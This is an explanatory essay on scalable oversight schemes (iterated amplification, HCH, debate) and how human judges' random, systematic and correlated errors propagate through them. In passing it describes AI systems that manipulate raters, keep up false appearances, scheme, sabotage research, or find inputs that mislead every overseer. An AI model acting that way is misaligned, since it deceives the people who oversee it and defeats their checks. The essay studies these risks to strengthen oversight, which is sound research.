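# Amplification with fallible humans, and how they could learn better ways of answering

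## How a person with machine help answers questions beyond their reach

In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, amplification means combining a person and several calls to a machine assistant into a more capable question-answerer. The person gets a question that is too hard for them, passes parts of the work to the assistant, and combines the replies. Researchers proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results no unaided person can check. In a related scheme, debate, two AI systems argue before the person. Most definitions of these schemes treat the person's way of answering as competent and fixed, but real people make mistakes and often have no idea how to approach a hard question.

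### The missing training signal

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is a way to tell how well the system is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts these signals by where they come from. Sometimes a program can provide the signal, such as by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. More often a person provides it, either by performing the task, such as labelling images, or by judging how well a system performed it. But a person can neither perform nor judge some tasks, such as designing a complicated transit system or managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

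Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would take about ten years for each lesson, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They also worry about training on something easy to measure that usually goes along with what one wants, such as users' reported satisfaction, because a system under strong pressure to raise it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

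The problem, now often called "amplified oversight", is still open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need so long to verify one contract that nobody could afford to label even a single training example. But if a second AI system can point to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read them and quickly judge whether the flaw is real. The paper's standard for oversight is feedback as good as the person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output and could reflect on it without limit.

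### One step of amplification, and then many

Suppose Anna has fifteen minutes to judge whether the evidence in a 300-page engineering report supports its recommendation that her town build a flood barrier. The example is invented, but the time limit comes from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where every human worker gets fifteen minutes. Anna can't read the whole report in that time, so she gives a machine assistant three smaller questions. What would the barrier cost, and do the cost tables add up? How much flood damage would it prevent in an average year? Does any chapter mention a harm that the summary leaves out?

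Anna learns from the replies that the barrier would cost 60 million, that the tables add up, and that it would save 4 million a year. She also learns that, according to chapter 9, the barrier would push water towards the next town downstream, and that nobody has estimated the cost of that harm. She works out that the barrier would pay for itself in fifteen years, which seems fine for something built to last fifty. But the downstream damage could cancel the gain, so she answers that the evidence does not yet support the recommendation. Anna has carried out one step of amplification, and her three smaller questions are a *decomposition*, a set of questions whose answers together settle the larger one.

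Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the assistant and $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. Given a question $Q$, the person asks the assistant a sub-question $Q_1$, receives the answer $A_1 = X(Q_1)$, and uses it to choose the next sub-question $Q_2$. After $k$ rounds of this, the person gives a final answer $A$.

The next step is *distillation*, which trains the model $X$ to give directly the answers that the slower amplified system gives. $X$ learns from pairs $(Q, A)$. In the example, $Q$ is the engineering report and the question, and $A$ is Anna's final verdict. The pair leaves out her three sub-questions, so $X$ need not follow her steps. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which they consider an advantage because solving a problem piece by piece is often very inefficient. Because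 Anna's time is scarce, they also train a second model, $H'$, to imitate how she chooses the next sub-question and combines the replies. $H'$ then generates the training data for $X$.

*Iterated amplification* alternates the two, so that each new model assists the person in the next round. At the start $X$ gives random replies, so Anna may as well work alone. She can settle small matters, such as whether one table adds up, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. With that help she can decide whether the cost estimate in one chapter holds, and $X$ learns to do this as well. She can judge whole reports only much later. Anna and several copies of $X$ can work inefficiently as long as they do somewhat better than one copy alone, because a gain of ten percent still gives $X$ something to learn from. But the designer must make sure that the training questions include all the sub-questions that come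 up along the way.

OpenAI describes two assumptions behind the method: the person can break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, and they can do very small pieces themselves. The 2018 experiments used a hand-written procedure in place of the person, so both assumptions were true by design. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

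If every round of training worked perfectly, the loop would approach an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH replaces the assistant with exact imitations of Anna, each with her own fifteen minutes and the same power to consult further imitations. Ought describes a finite version, which caps the total number of calls to the human worker, and HCH as the result of removing the cap. Ought prefers to imagine that each call returns at once; otherwise the whole tree of helpers would have to finish within the first Anna's fifteen minutes. If every Anna asks three sub-questions and the tree goes four levels below the first, 121 Annas do about 30 hours of work in total. At ten levels, 88,573 Annas do about 22,000 hours. Nobody can run HCH in full, but it gives a precise meaning to "what Anna would say with unlimited help from herself". It is also a *fixed point* of amplification,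 meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged, because Anna with HCH to consult gives the same answers HCH already gives.

Each of the thousands of Annas follows Anna's *answering strategy*, which is her rule for whether to answer a question or split it, whom to ask, and how to combine the replies. In the example, her strategy was to ask about costs, benefits and omissions, and to let a harm that had no price put on it hold up an otherwise good investment. Christiano and colleagues stress that training uses no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the replies, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. They see this as a strength because the model learns the goal and the competence at the same time, but the model also learns whatever is wrong with the strategy.

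### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the other main way of extending a person's judgement, a training game called debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A *judge*, who is a person or a model standing in for one, reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever side said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

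Suppose Anna is judging a debate. One debater claims that the flood report supports its recommendation. The other objects that the barrier would flood the next town, and shows her the paragraph in chapter 9. The first replies that chapter 9 describes an early design, and that the final one, on page 210, has a spillway that solves the problem. If the second debater has no good response, Anna can decide after reading two short passages. She has followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments about the barrier. The hope is that she can learn something about the whole tree from this path, because each debater picked the strongest move it could find. That hope depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

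In amplification, Anna has to come up with the sub-questions, while in debate the debaters find the points worth discussing. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate, since it could work even where finding a revealing sub-question would take superhuman skill. Anna still has to recognise a good argument.

### Where the ideas came from

Work on amplification began with Paul Christiano, who described HCH in January 2016 and later worked on the schemes at OpenAI. The research organisation Ought took up the human side. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described its Factored Cognition project as an attempt to find out whether people can answer a difficult question together when they each see only a small piece of it and don't know the big picture. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published debate in May 2018, and report that they came up with it while trying to understand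 amplification better. The paper on iterated amplification followed in October.

Debate has since become part of plans for showing that particular systems are safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage that research. Its four key claims are that the system has become good at the debate game, that a system which does well at the game is mostly honest, that the system stays about as honest once in use, and that its place of use can tolerate some errors. It is hard to see how the second claim could hold if the judge rewards the wrong arguments.

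### Three ways for Anna to go wrong

The simplest kind of mistake is a slip. Anna reads 4 million a year as 40 million, concludes that the barrier pays for itself in eighteen months, and stops worrying about the town downstream. On another afternoon she would have read the figure correctly, so this is a *random error*, a mistake that varies between attempts. Repetition and voting reduce such errors. If Anna misreads the figure one time in ten, and three copies of her read it independently, at least two of them get it wrong only about 3 times in 100. Slips are still a problem in a large tree. Ought notes that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls, that a mistake by the person at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that a mistake further down can do the same if whoever receives it isn't careful.

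Voting doesn't correct a *systematic error*, which the same person, or most people, make every time they meet the question. Suppose Anna trusts long replies more than short ones, and asks two copies of the assistant whether the building costs are likely to overrun. One gives a correct one-line answer and the other a wrong two-page answer, and she believes the longer one. Every copy of her does the same, so they vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues discuss this bias. Raters who are tired, or who have trouble evaluating a response's content, may fall back on the rule that longer is better, and models trained to predict raters' verdicts do favour length, though Shah and colleagues note that the models may only have learned that informative answers tend to be long. They suggest avoiding situations where the bias is extreme, or building a model of the bias and correcting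 for it, which works only as well as someone understands the bias.

Anna's last problem is with the 4 million itself. The engineers got this figure from thirty years of flood records, but most of the barrier's value lies in stopping the kind of flood that comes once in several centuries. Estimating a flood of that size from thirty years of data takes statistical methods with well-known weaknesses. Anna has never heard of these methods, so she doesn't think to ask about them. She makes no slip, no bias misleads her, and the assistant answers each of her questions accurately. Yet if chapter 9 had contained no warning, she would have approved the barrier based on a number that nobody had examined. She doesn't know how to approach the question, and neither do her 88,572 imitations. Ought points out that each person in the tree can reduce their own responsibility by delegating most of the work,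 but still has to delegate it correctly.

From outside, this looks much like a systematic error, since it recurs and voting doesn't remove it. Some cases will be hard to classify, but the two need different repairs. Anna will agree when reminded that length is no sign of quality, because she already knew it, but for the flood records she needs a method that she doesn't have. Debate helps with part of this, since a debater can bring up the thirty years of records for her. She must still decide whether the extrapolation is sound, and Irving and colleagues concede that sophisticated arguments may depend on machinery that the judge doesn't understand. The debater would first have to convince her that the machinery works, which they say "might prove to be impossible".

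Anna may not have to learn to answer better. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable assistant could also take over finding useful sub-questions, so that Anna would only have to check a decomposition someone else had found. The assumption that she can do this is called *weak* factored cognition, and the assumption that she can find a decomposition herself is called *strong* factored cognition. But she may be unable to check one either, for the same reason that she never thought to ask. Irving and colleagues list teaching people to judge better, and letting them improve with practice, among the possible remedies for poor judging, but give no method for either.

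If Anna does have to learn, it is no longer clear what "amplified Anna" refers to. HCH consists of copies of one person at one moment. If Anna takes a statistics course in March, the HCH built from her in February and the one built in April are different answerers, and the definition doesn't specify which is the target or which is better. The later one isn't always better, because people also learn bad methods, sometimes from a persuasive assistant. The training loop doesn't protect against this. Christiano and colleagues keep retraining $H'$ because the replies that the person has to deal with change as $X$ improves, and the same retraining would carry over anything Anna had learned in the meantime, sound or not.

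## The fixed point that amplification aims at

The HCH built from Anna in February and the one built in April differ because they solve different equations, and Anna herself is part of each equation. For this purpose an assistant is just a table with one reply for every question anyone might ask it. If questions and replies can run to ten pages at most, the table is absurdly large but finite. Call it $X$. Let Anna answer every possible question with $X$ to consult, using a fresh copy of her for each, and the answers make up a new table, $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$. So amplification is an operator that takes in one table and gives back another. HCH is a table that comes back unchanged:

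$$X = \operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$$

Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) gives the same definition in words, for a person called Hugh and his question-answering machine.

Nobody can write this table down directly, but we can try to approach it in steps. We start with a useless assistant $X_0$ that replies "I don't know" to everything, and set $X_{n+1} = \operatorname{Amplify}^H(X_n)$. Then $X_1$ is in effect Anna on her own, $X_2$ is Anna consulting Anna, and $X_3$ is Anna consulting Annas who consult Annas. The process is finished if it reaches a table that the next step doesn't change. HCH is such a table because every Anna in it could already consult HCH, so "HCH consulting HCH" is still HCH.

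### A list of eight numbers

Suppose Anna only has time to add two numbers, and someone asks her for the total of 7, 12, 5, 9, 20, 3, 8 and 6. Her strategy is to total a list of one or two numbers herself. She cuts any longer list in half, asks the assistant for the total of each half, and adds the replies. If either reply is "I don't know", she answers "I don't know" too.

| | Two numbers | Four numbers | Eight numbers |
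|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$: Anna alone | correct | don't know | don't know |
| $X_2$: Anna consulting $X_1$ | correct | correct | don't know |
| $X_3$: Anna consulting $X_2$ | correct | correct | correct |

At the third level, Anna asks for the totals of the two halves, gets 33 and 37, and answers 70. In total, seven Annas have each done one addition. A fourth level would not change the answer for this list, but it would let her total sixteen numbers, and twenty levels would be enough for a million.

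Anna's strategy also rules out wrong solutions. In any table that solves the equation, the totals for pairs must be right, because she works those out without looking at the table. The totals for lists of three or four must then be right too, because she gets them by adding smaller totals that are right, and the same reasoning extends to longer lists. So the equation has exactly one solution for these questions, and repeated amplification reaches it even if the assistant's first answers are nonsense.

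This method works for far more than addition. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, replaces Anna with an idealised person who can do any computation whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. In one of its proofs, the person carries out one step of a computer program, writes down the program's current state, and passes it to the next copy. When the program halts, the copies pass the answer back up. The notes must stay short enough for a person to copy, so this covers only problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (the class PSPACE). The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids this limit by using smaller questions. The person asks what symbol was in one memory cell at one step, and works it out from answers about the step before. This lets HCH solve any problem that a program can decide in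 exponential time.

These proofs show that some strategy would make the fixed point answer correctly. Hubinger assumes the person is following that strategy and doesn't explain how they would learn it. Readers also disputed what results about a fixed point are worth. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems this hard, so nobody can build the fixed point, and arguments for its safety don't apply to the machines people do build. Another replied that trained models are never literally optimal, but it is still useful to know what an optimal one would do. The reply is clearly right about the list of eight, where three steps reach the fixed point's answer exactly. It is weaker for a question that takes a billion steps.

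### A question without a method

Suppose we now ask Anna how high the river would rise in a flood that comes once in 500 years. She has the thirty years of records but still lacks the statistics. Perhaps she reports the highest flood on record, 4.1 metres, without consulting the assistant. Then $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ gives 4.1 metres whatever $X$ is, so the climb reaches its fixed point in one step, but the answer at that fixed point is wrong.

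She could be more modest and ask, "How does one estimate a flood larger than any on record?" But the copy who receives this question knows exactly what Anna knows. That copy can ask another, and the tree can grow to any depth, but no one in it will have heard of the method. If they are all honest, the answer that comes back to the top is "I don't know".

Enough copies of Anna might reinvent these statistical methods, since people invented them once. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem HCH could solve if each person had one day and ten queries, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. paulfchristiano guessed that it might take someone from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on pointers to material instead of copying it out. He added that it was hard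 to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Neither of them had evidence, but the difficulty raised in the reply is real. Three million years of work don't help much if nobody ever has more than a day to take in what the others have found. Even if the hopeful guess is right, Anna needs a way to divide up research on a subject that no one in the tree understands. If she lacks that too, extra levels only add more people in her position.

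### When every answer fits

Anna might also pass a question to the assistant unchanged and repeat its reply. Then $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)(Q) = X(Q)$, and the equation for this question becomes $X(Q) = X(Q)$. Every answer satisfies it, including "60 million", "no" and "banana".

This can happen to someone who isn't lazy. Say the flood barrier is 500 metres long. When someone asks Anna for the total cost, she asks the assistant for the cost per metre and multiplies by 500. When someone asks her for the cost per metre, she asks for the total and divides by 500. Both methods are sensible, but nobody in the tree ever opens the cost tables, so any pair of answers that fits together solves the equation, such as a total of 60 million with 120,000 per metre, or 90 million with 180,000 per metre.

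Richard Kennaway raised the problem in the comments by asking how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh would ask the machine, then the imitation of Hugh must do the same, and if he wouldn't, the machine is never used. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies recurse forever without doing any work. But Hugh can answer what he is able to answer and split up only what is too complicated. He can also pass down a record of all the questions above him, and report back that he made no progress. Such a record would fix the cost estimate, because the Anna with the question about the cost per metre would see that it came from an Anna who wanted the total, and would go to the cost tables instead.

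cousin_it was worried about something worse than a wrong number. HCH might contain a "universal answer" which brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, and this would be a perfectly good fixed point. paulfchristiano accepted the point. If the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that some chain of them never ends, then the equation has a whole class of solutions even after one has specified the person. If one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

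### Making the questions end

Kennaway suggested that Hugh should consult the machine only about questions smaller than the one he is answering, in some sense that rules out an endless chain. For a list of numbers, "smaller" can mean shorter. For a flood barrier, it is much harder to say which questions are smaller. The cost per metre looks like a smaller question than the total cost, but that did not prevent an endless chain.

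A call budget forces the chain to end whatever strategy Anna uses. Each question comes with a budget, which is a number. She must give a smaller budget to every question she passes on, and when the budget is zero she answers alone. In the simplest version the budget drops by one each time, which gives a tree of finite depth. The single equation then becomes a series of definitions, $X_b = \operatorname{Amplify}^H(X_{b-1})$, and each budget $b$ has only one result.

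Limiting each participant's time would not be enough, as *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains for computer programs that consult one another. A program that runs only briefly can still call a copy of itself with an exponentially larger time limit, because writing down a large number takes little time. A chain of such calls can give it the result of any computation that eventually finishes. The post proposes using the size of the first question to set a limit for every program further down the chain. Only a finite set of programs then consult each other, and the post concludes that a consistent set of answers exists. One commenter thought the proof was not yet rigorous but expected it to work.

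But a budget only guarantees that some answer comes out. The last Anna in the chain has nobody left to ask. If she guesses 60 million when asked for the total cost and 100,000 when asked for the cost per metre, every even budget gives a total of 60 million and every odd budget gives 50 million. However large the budget, the result is one uninformed guess that other Annas have multiplied and divided by 500. The last Anna would do better to say "I don't know", which would at least show the person at the top that something had gone wrong.

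The version closest to actual training has people consult a predictor's guesses. For a prediction algorithm $P$, paulfchristiano defines $\text{HCH}^P$ as $P$'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$. When Anna asks a question, $P$ returns its guess at once, so no tree of imitations has to run. In a comment, Rafael Harth describes building $\text{HCH}^P$ in stages. $P$ first learns to predict the unaided person, and each later version learns from the one before, although reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds of training. $\text{HCH}^P$ can't be more capable than $P$, and paulfchristiano suspects it would be less capable. He also warns against confusing it with $P$'s prediction of HCH, which would generally be more accurate but is harder to implement.

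Having a predictor doesn't remove the wrong solutions either. If $P$ predicts a total of 90 million and a cost of 180,000 per metre, Anna confirms each figure by multiplying or dividing the other, so no training example contradicts the predictions. Building up in stages gives the process a starting point, but where it ends may depend on $P$'s early guesses.

### When a solution must exist

Some questions have the opposite problem. When someone asks Anna, "Is HCH's answer to this question 'no'?", she looks up the assistant's reply and truthfully answers "yes" if it is "no" and "no" if it is "yes". No table therefore solves the equation, and the climb alternates between "yes" and "no" for ever.

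A fixed point does exist if the assistant can answer at random. If the assistant answers "yes" with probability $p$, then Anna answers "yes" with probability $1-p$, and the two are equal when $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so an assistant that flips a coin is a fixed point. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this idea for programs that can query an oracle about other programs with access to the same oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below $p$, and may answer at random when the two are equal. The paper proves that there is an oracle that does this consistently for every program that is certain to finish.

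Much the same reasoning works for Anna. Write $X(A \mid Q)$ for the probability that the assistant replies $A$ to $Q$, and $H$ for the probabilities with which Anna picks her sub-question and her final answer. If she consults the assistant once, she gives the answer $A$ with probability

$$\sum_{Q_1,\,A_1} H(Q_1 \mid Q)\; X(A_1 \mid Q_1)\; H(A \mid Q, Q_1, A_1).$$

Each term is one way the consultation could go. If Anna consults the assistant up to $k$ times, each term contains a product of up to $k$ of the assistant's probabilities, so the sum is a polynomial in them. Fallenstein and colleagues use the same expansion for programs that make a limited number of calls. Polynomials are continuous, so a small enough change in the assistant changes Anna's answers only slightly.

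Brouwer's fixed-point theorem needs this condition. *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a page from the Lean project for computer-checked proofs, states that every continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set in $\mathbb{R}^d$ to itself has a fixed point. The possible probability tables form such a set. It is compact because it is closed and bounded, and convex because a mixture of two tables is again a table. A fixed point therefore exists whenever there are finitely many possible questions and answers, Anna makes a limited number of consultations, and each reply is an independent random draw. Fallenstein and colleagues must handle infinitely many questions and an oracle whose answers jump at the threshold, so they use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, as *Bounded Oracle Induction* notes.

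The theorem gives no reason to expect only one fixed point, or a good one. Suppose Anna has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, so she asks the assistant three times and goes with the majority. If the assistant says "yes" with probability $p$, she says "yes" with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. Repeating this step from 0.6 gives 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 and converges to a certain "yes", while starting from 0.4 leads to a certain "no", even though Anna's own judgment contributed nothing to either answer.

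Game theory has the same problem, because many games have several equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each equilibrium there is an oracle that makes the players play it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), which concerns players who must form beliefs about each other's strategies, the oracle selects one fixed point and all the players know which. In amplification, the starting model and the details of training must determine the fixed point, and nobody may notice which one it is.

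### What the definition assumes

Harth writes $\text{HCH}_{h,t}$, where $h$ is the human and $t$ is the time each copy has to think. Nothing in the equation improves either one once it is chosen, so HCH captures the person at one moment, although in real life they would go on learning. The definition also assumes that this person's strategy is already competent, but doesn't enforce it. Anna would still satisfy the definition if she reported 4.1 metres to every copy of herself. paulfchristiano hopes that the practical versions will match the person's enlightened judgement, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise".

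Part of that competence is knowing how much to trust the replies. If Anna accepts nothing she can't check, she is safe from brainwashing messages, but she can't total eight numbers, because she would have to trust the totals of the two halves. paulfchristiano describes this as a tension, in which a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person can have both.

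Kennaway thought the scheme gained little because, if Hugh asks only smaller questions, HCH gives the answer unaided Hugh would have given anyway, only faster. That fairly describes the list of eight, which Anna could have totalled herself with seven additions. But speed matters a great deal to somebody with fifteen minutes and a question that takes 22,000 hours. A more serious consequence of his argument is that HCH also makes any mistake that Hugh would make however long he worked.

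In return for these assumptions, the definition needs very little information about the person. To fill in one entry of $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$, an experimenter gives Anna a question and an assistant and records her answer. This black-box access is enough, so nobody has to know what goes on in her head, list her beliefs, work out what she wants or have a theory of rationality. To define what Anna would conclude if she thought for ten thousand years, someone would first have to decide whether she gets bored, whom she talks to, and whether the person at the end still counts as Anna. HCH instead uses only what she does in fifteen minutes, many times over. paulfchristiano considered HCH the best way he had of making "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems.

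Holding Anna fixed is part of what makes this possible, since recording her answers doesn't settle which changes would make her a better reasoner.

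## How human errors spread, and rules that tolerate them

HCH copies Anna's mistakes along with her good judgment, and a large tree gives each mistake many chances to do damage. How much damage they do depends on her error rate and on whether her copies go wrong on the same questions.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

Suppose the verdict on the flood barrier depends on 100 answers that must all be right, and each copy of Anna gets hers wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 100 answers are right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the tree is usually wrong.

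Voting fixes this with little extra work. If three copies answer each question, the majority is wrong with probability $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3$, or about 0.03%, and the verdict is right about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that half of Anna's errors are systematic. On one question in 200 every copy gives the same wrong answer, and on all the others each copy slips 0.5% of the time. Anna's overall error rate is still about 1%, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by counting her mistakes. Voting tells them apart very clearly:

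| Chance that all 100 answers are right | One copy per question | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors random | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Half the errors systematic | 37% | 60% | 61% |

Adding more copies can't raise the second row above $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. Voting can even make errors more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of getting a particular question wrong, a majority vote of 101 copies gets it wrong about 98% of the time.

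As long as the errors are random, a few extra voters per question are enough even in a huge tree. The ten-level tree had 88,573 Annas. With three votes on each question, about 26 wrong answers remain on average. With five, fewer than one remains, and with seven there is a 97% chance that none do. The voters also have to agree on which sub-questions to ask, to keep the tree from growing much larger. If each of three copies chooses her own three sub-questions, and each sub-question goes to three more copies, the tree grows ninefold at every level and needs nearly 12 billion Annas. If the three copies first agree on one set of sub-questions, about 266,000 are enough.

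### Getting the copies to agree

Paul Christiano took up this problem in 2016 under the name *reliability amplification*, which means combining several copies of an agent into one that fails less often. He modeled failures worse than accidental mistakes, in which a copy behaves well with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise does whatever an adversary would do.

He proposed that three copies talk for a while and each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. Two or more of the copies are adversaries only about $3\varepsilon^2$ of the time, which is rare enough to ignore. Exactly one is an adversary about $3\varepsilon$ of the time. If the group picked a suggestion at random, it would follow that adversary in a third of those cases, so it would fail with probability $\varepsilon$, no better than a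 single copy. Any improvement therefore has to come from the two good copies recognising good suggestions.

That is easy when the question is what 33 and 37 add up to, but harder when it is how to investigate a flood barrier, because three people may come up with three different sensible plans. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to tell which answer is bad, and the failure rate never drops below 1%.

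Tasks with several steps make this worse. Once the group adopts one copy's plan, the others may not understand it well enough to carry on if that copy fails later, so they have to spend some of their fifteen minutes discussing a plan that any of them could continue. The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, since one brilliant adversary could outmanoeuvre two honest people of ordinary talent.

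Amplification raises the error rate, and voting lowers it. Suppose each round of amplification combines ten decisions, any of which can spoil the result, and is followed by a perfect majority vote of three. An initial failure rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two, but an initial rate of 1% rises to 2.6%, then 13%, then 86%. The initial rate must be below about 0.35% for errors to shrink. Christiano argues more generally that if voting shrinks errors more than proportionally and amplification only multiplies them, a small enough error rate keeps shrinking. He thought it plausible, but "definitely not a sure thing", that the copies could become more capable and more reliable together.

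A recent, related method combines several AI models and declines to answer when it can't get a safe result from them. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes guarantees that hold even when an adversary controls just under half of the models. The strength of these guarantees depends on how much the good models' outputs overlap, which is the same difficulty as Christiano's with the 99 good answers. The speaker has no method for obtaining the good models.

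### Inputs that fail every time

None of this helps if one input misleads every copy of Anna. Christiano called the problem of making such inputs harder to find *security amplification*. He preferred to measure how hard they are to find rather than how common they are, because somebody may be looking for them. If only one in a billion possible paragraphs is misleading, it is too rare to be likely to turn up by accident, but training an assistant to win Anna's approval may well find it, because that training searches for paragraphs she approves of.

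His idea was that no copy should read the whole input. Suppose a certain phrase makes Anna lose her judgment. One copy could see only the first word, another only the second, and a third could ask them both what their words mean. The attacker then can't just write the phrase in the input, but has to get Anna's own copies to produce it while they discuss the text.

*universality and security amplification* explains how this might build up over many rounds. Suppose a group of copies breaks every complicated input into pieces so simple that no piece can mislead a single copy. Then the simplest attack on the group must be more complicated than the simplest attack on one copy. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds no attack of a feasible size remains. For this to work, someone has to define how to break inputs down and what "complicated" means. They also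 have to show that every input above some basic level splits into simpler pieces, that every input below that level is safe, and that a group of well-behaved members behaves well as a group.

The procedure depends on many conditions, and Christiano later added a note saying that it could not solve the problem by itself. Isolating words may protect Anna from a harmful phrase, but an argument made of harmless words can still be bad if its steps don't fit together, so somebody still has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

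### Errors that arrive together

Different sources of evidence often fail for the same reason, and copies of one person are an extreme case of this problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine the problem in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Such research would produce an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

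They imagine an AI system that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading (the numbers here are invented). If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 6 in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and they all mislead if it is false. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high, even though nobody has made a mistake in any individual paper.

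Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. The AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. The human reviewers share biases, which can produce systematic errors in oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn of this in *Confirmation Bias*. Pieces of research share assumptions and methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but comparing papers two at a time may miss others.

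For example, three checkers might each give a wrong answer half the time. The first two err independently, and the third is wrong whenever exactly one of the others is wrong, and right otherwise. Any two of the three then err independently of each other. But exactly two of them are wrong 75% of the time, so the majority is wrong that often, compared with 50% if all three were independent.

This is awkward for amplification and debate, because both have to combine partial answers. Debate typically breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the conclusion is right if all the steps are. A safety estimate instead combines many uncertain judgments, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to do this when the uncertainties are correlated. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most would leave less evidence to combine, but the estimate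 would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues point to a method from safety engineering that maps the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a network, though it can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of.

Their case rests mostly on argument, and they don't estimate how strong the correlations are in practice. One of their proposed experiments would test whether AI agents can correctly combine predictions about correlated events.

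### Counting the checker's own mistakes

A check can fail because it covered the wrong part of the answer, or because the person carried it out badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put separate limits on these two failures. Their example is a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

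Let $q$ be the highest possible chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99 times in 100, so $q = 0.99$. Let $c$ be the lowest possible chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The formula takes the pessimistic view that a botched check always lets a false claim through.

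The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, she accepts only when the score reaches 20. For a false claim, the score behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds whatever the model replies and whenever the organiser chooses to stop.

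This protection makes true claims harder to accept, because they have to pass every check. If the model always supplies adequate replies, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after $n$ checks is only $c^n$. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and $c = 0.9$, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The exact number is 332, and $0.9^{332}$ is practically zero. To guarantee that she accepts a conflict-free schedule 90% of the time, she could get no more than about one check in 2,800 wrong.

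To test whether someone has multiplied two large matrices correctly, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with redoing the whole multiplication, with the same total effort allowed for each. Redoing it would be a perfect test for a machine, but they assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, and so could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time. The five small tests reduce that to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. This result depends on how hard they assume each job is for a person. If they halve the assumed mental load of redoing the multiplication, then redoing it also meets both of their targets.

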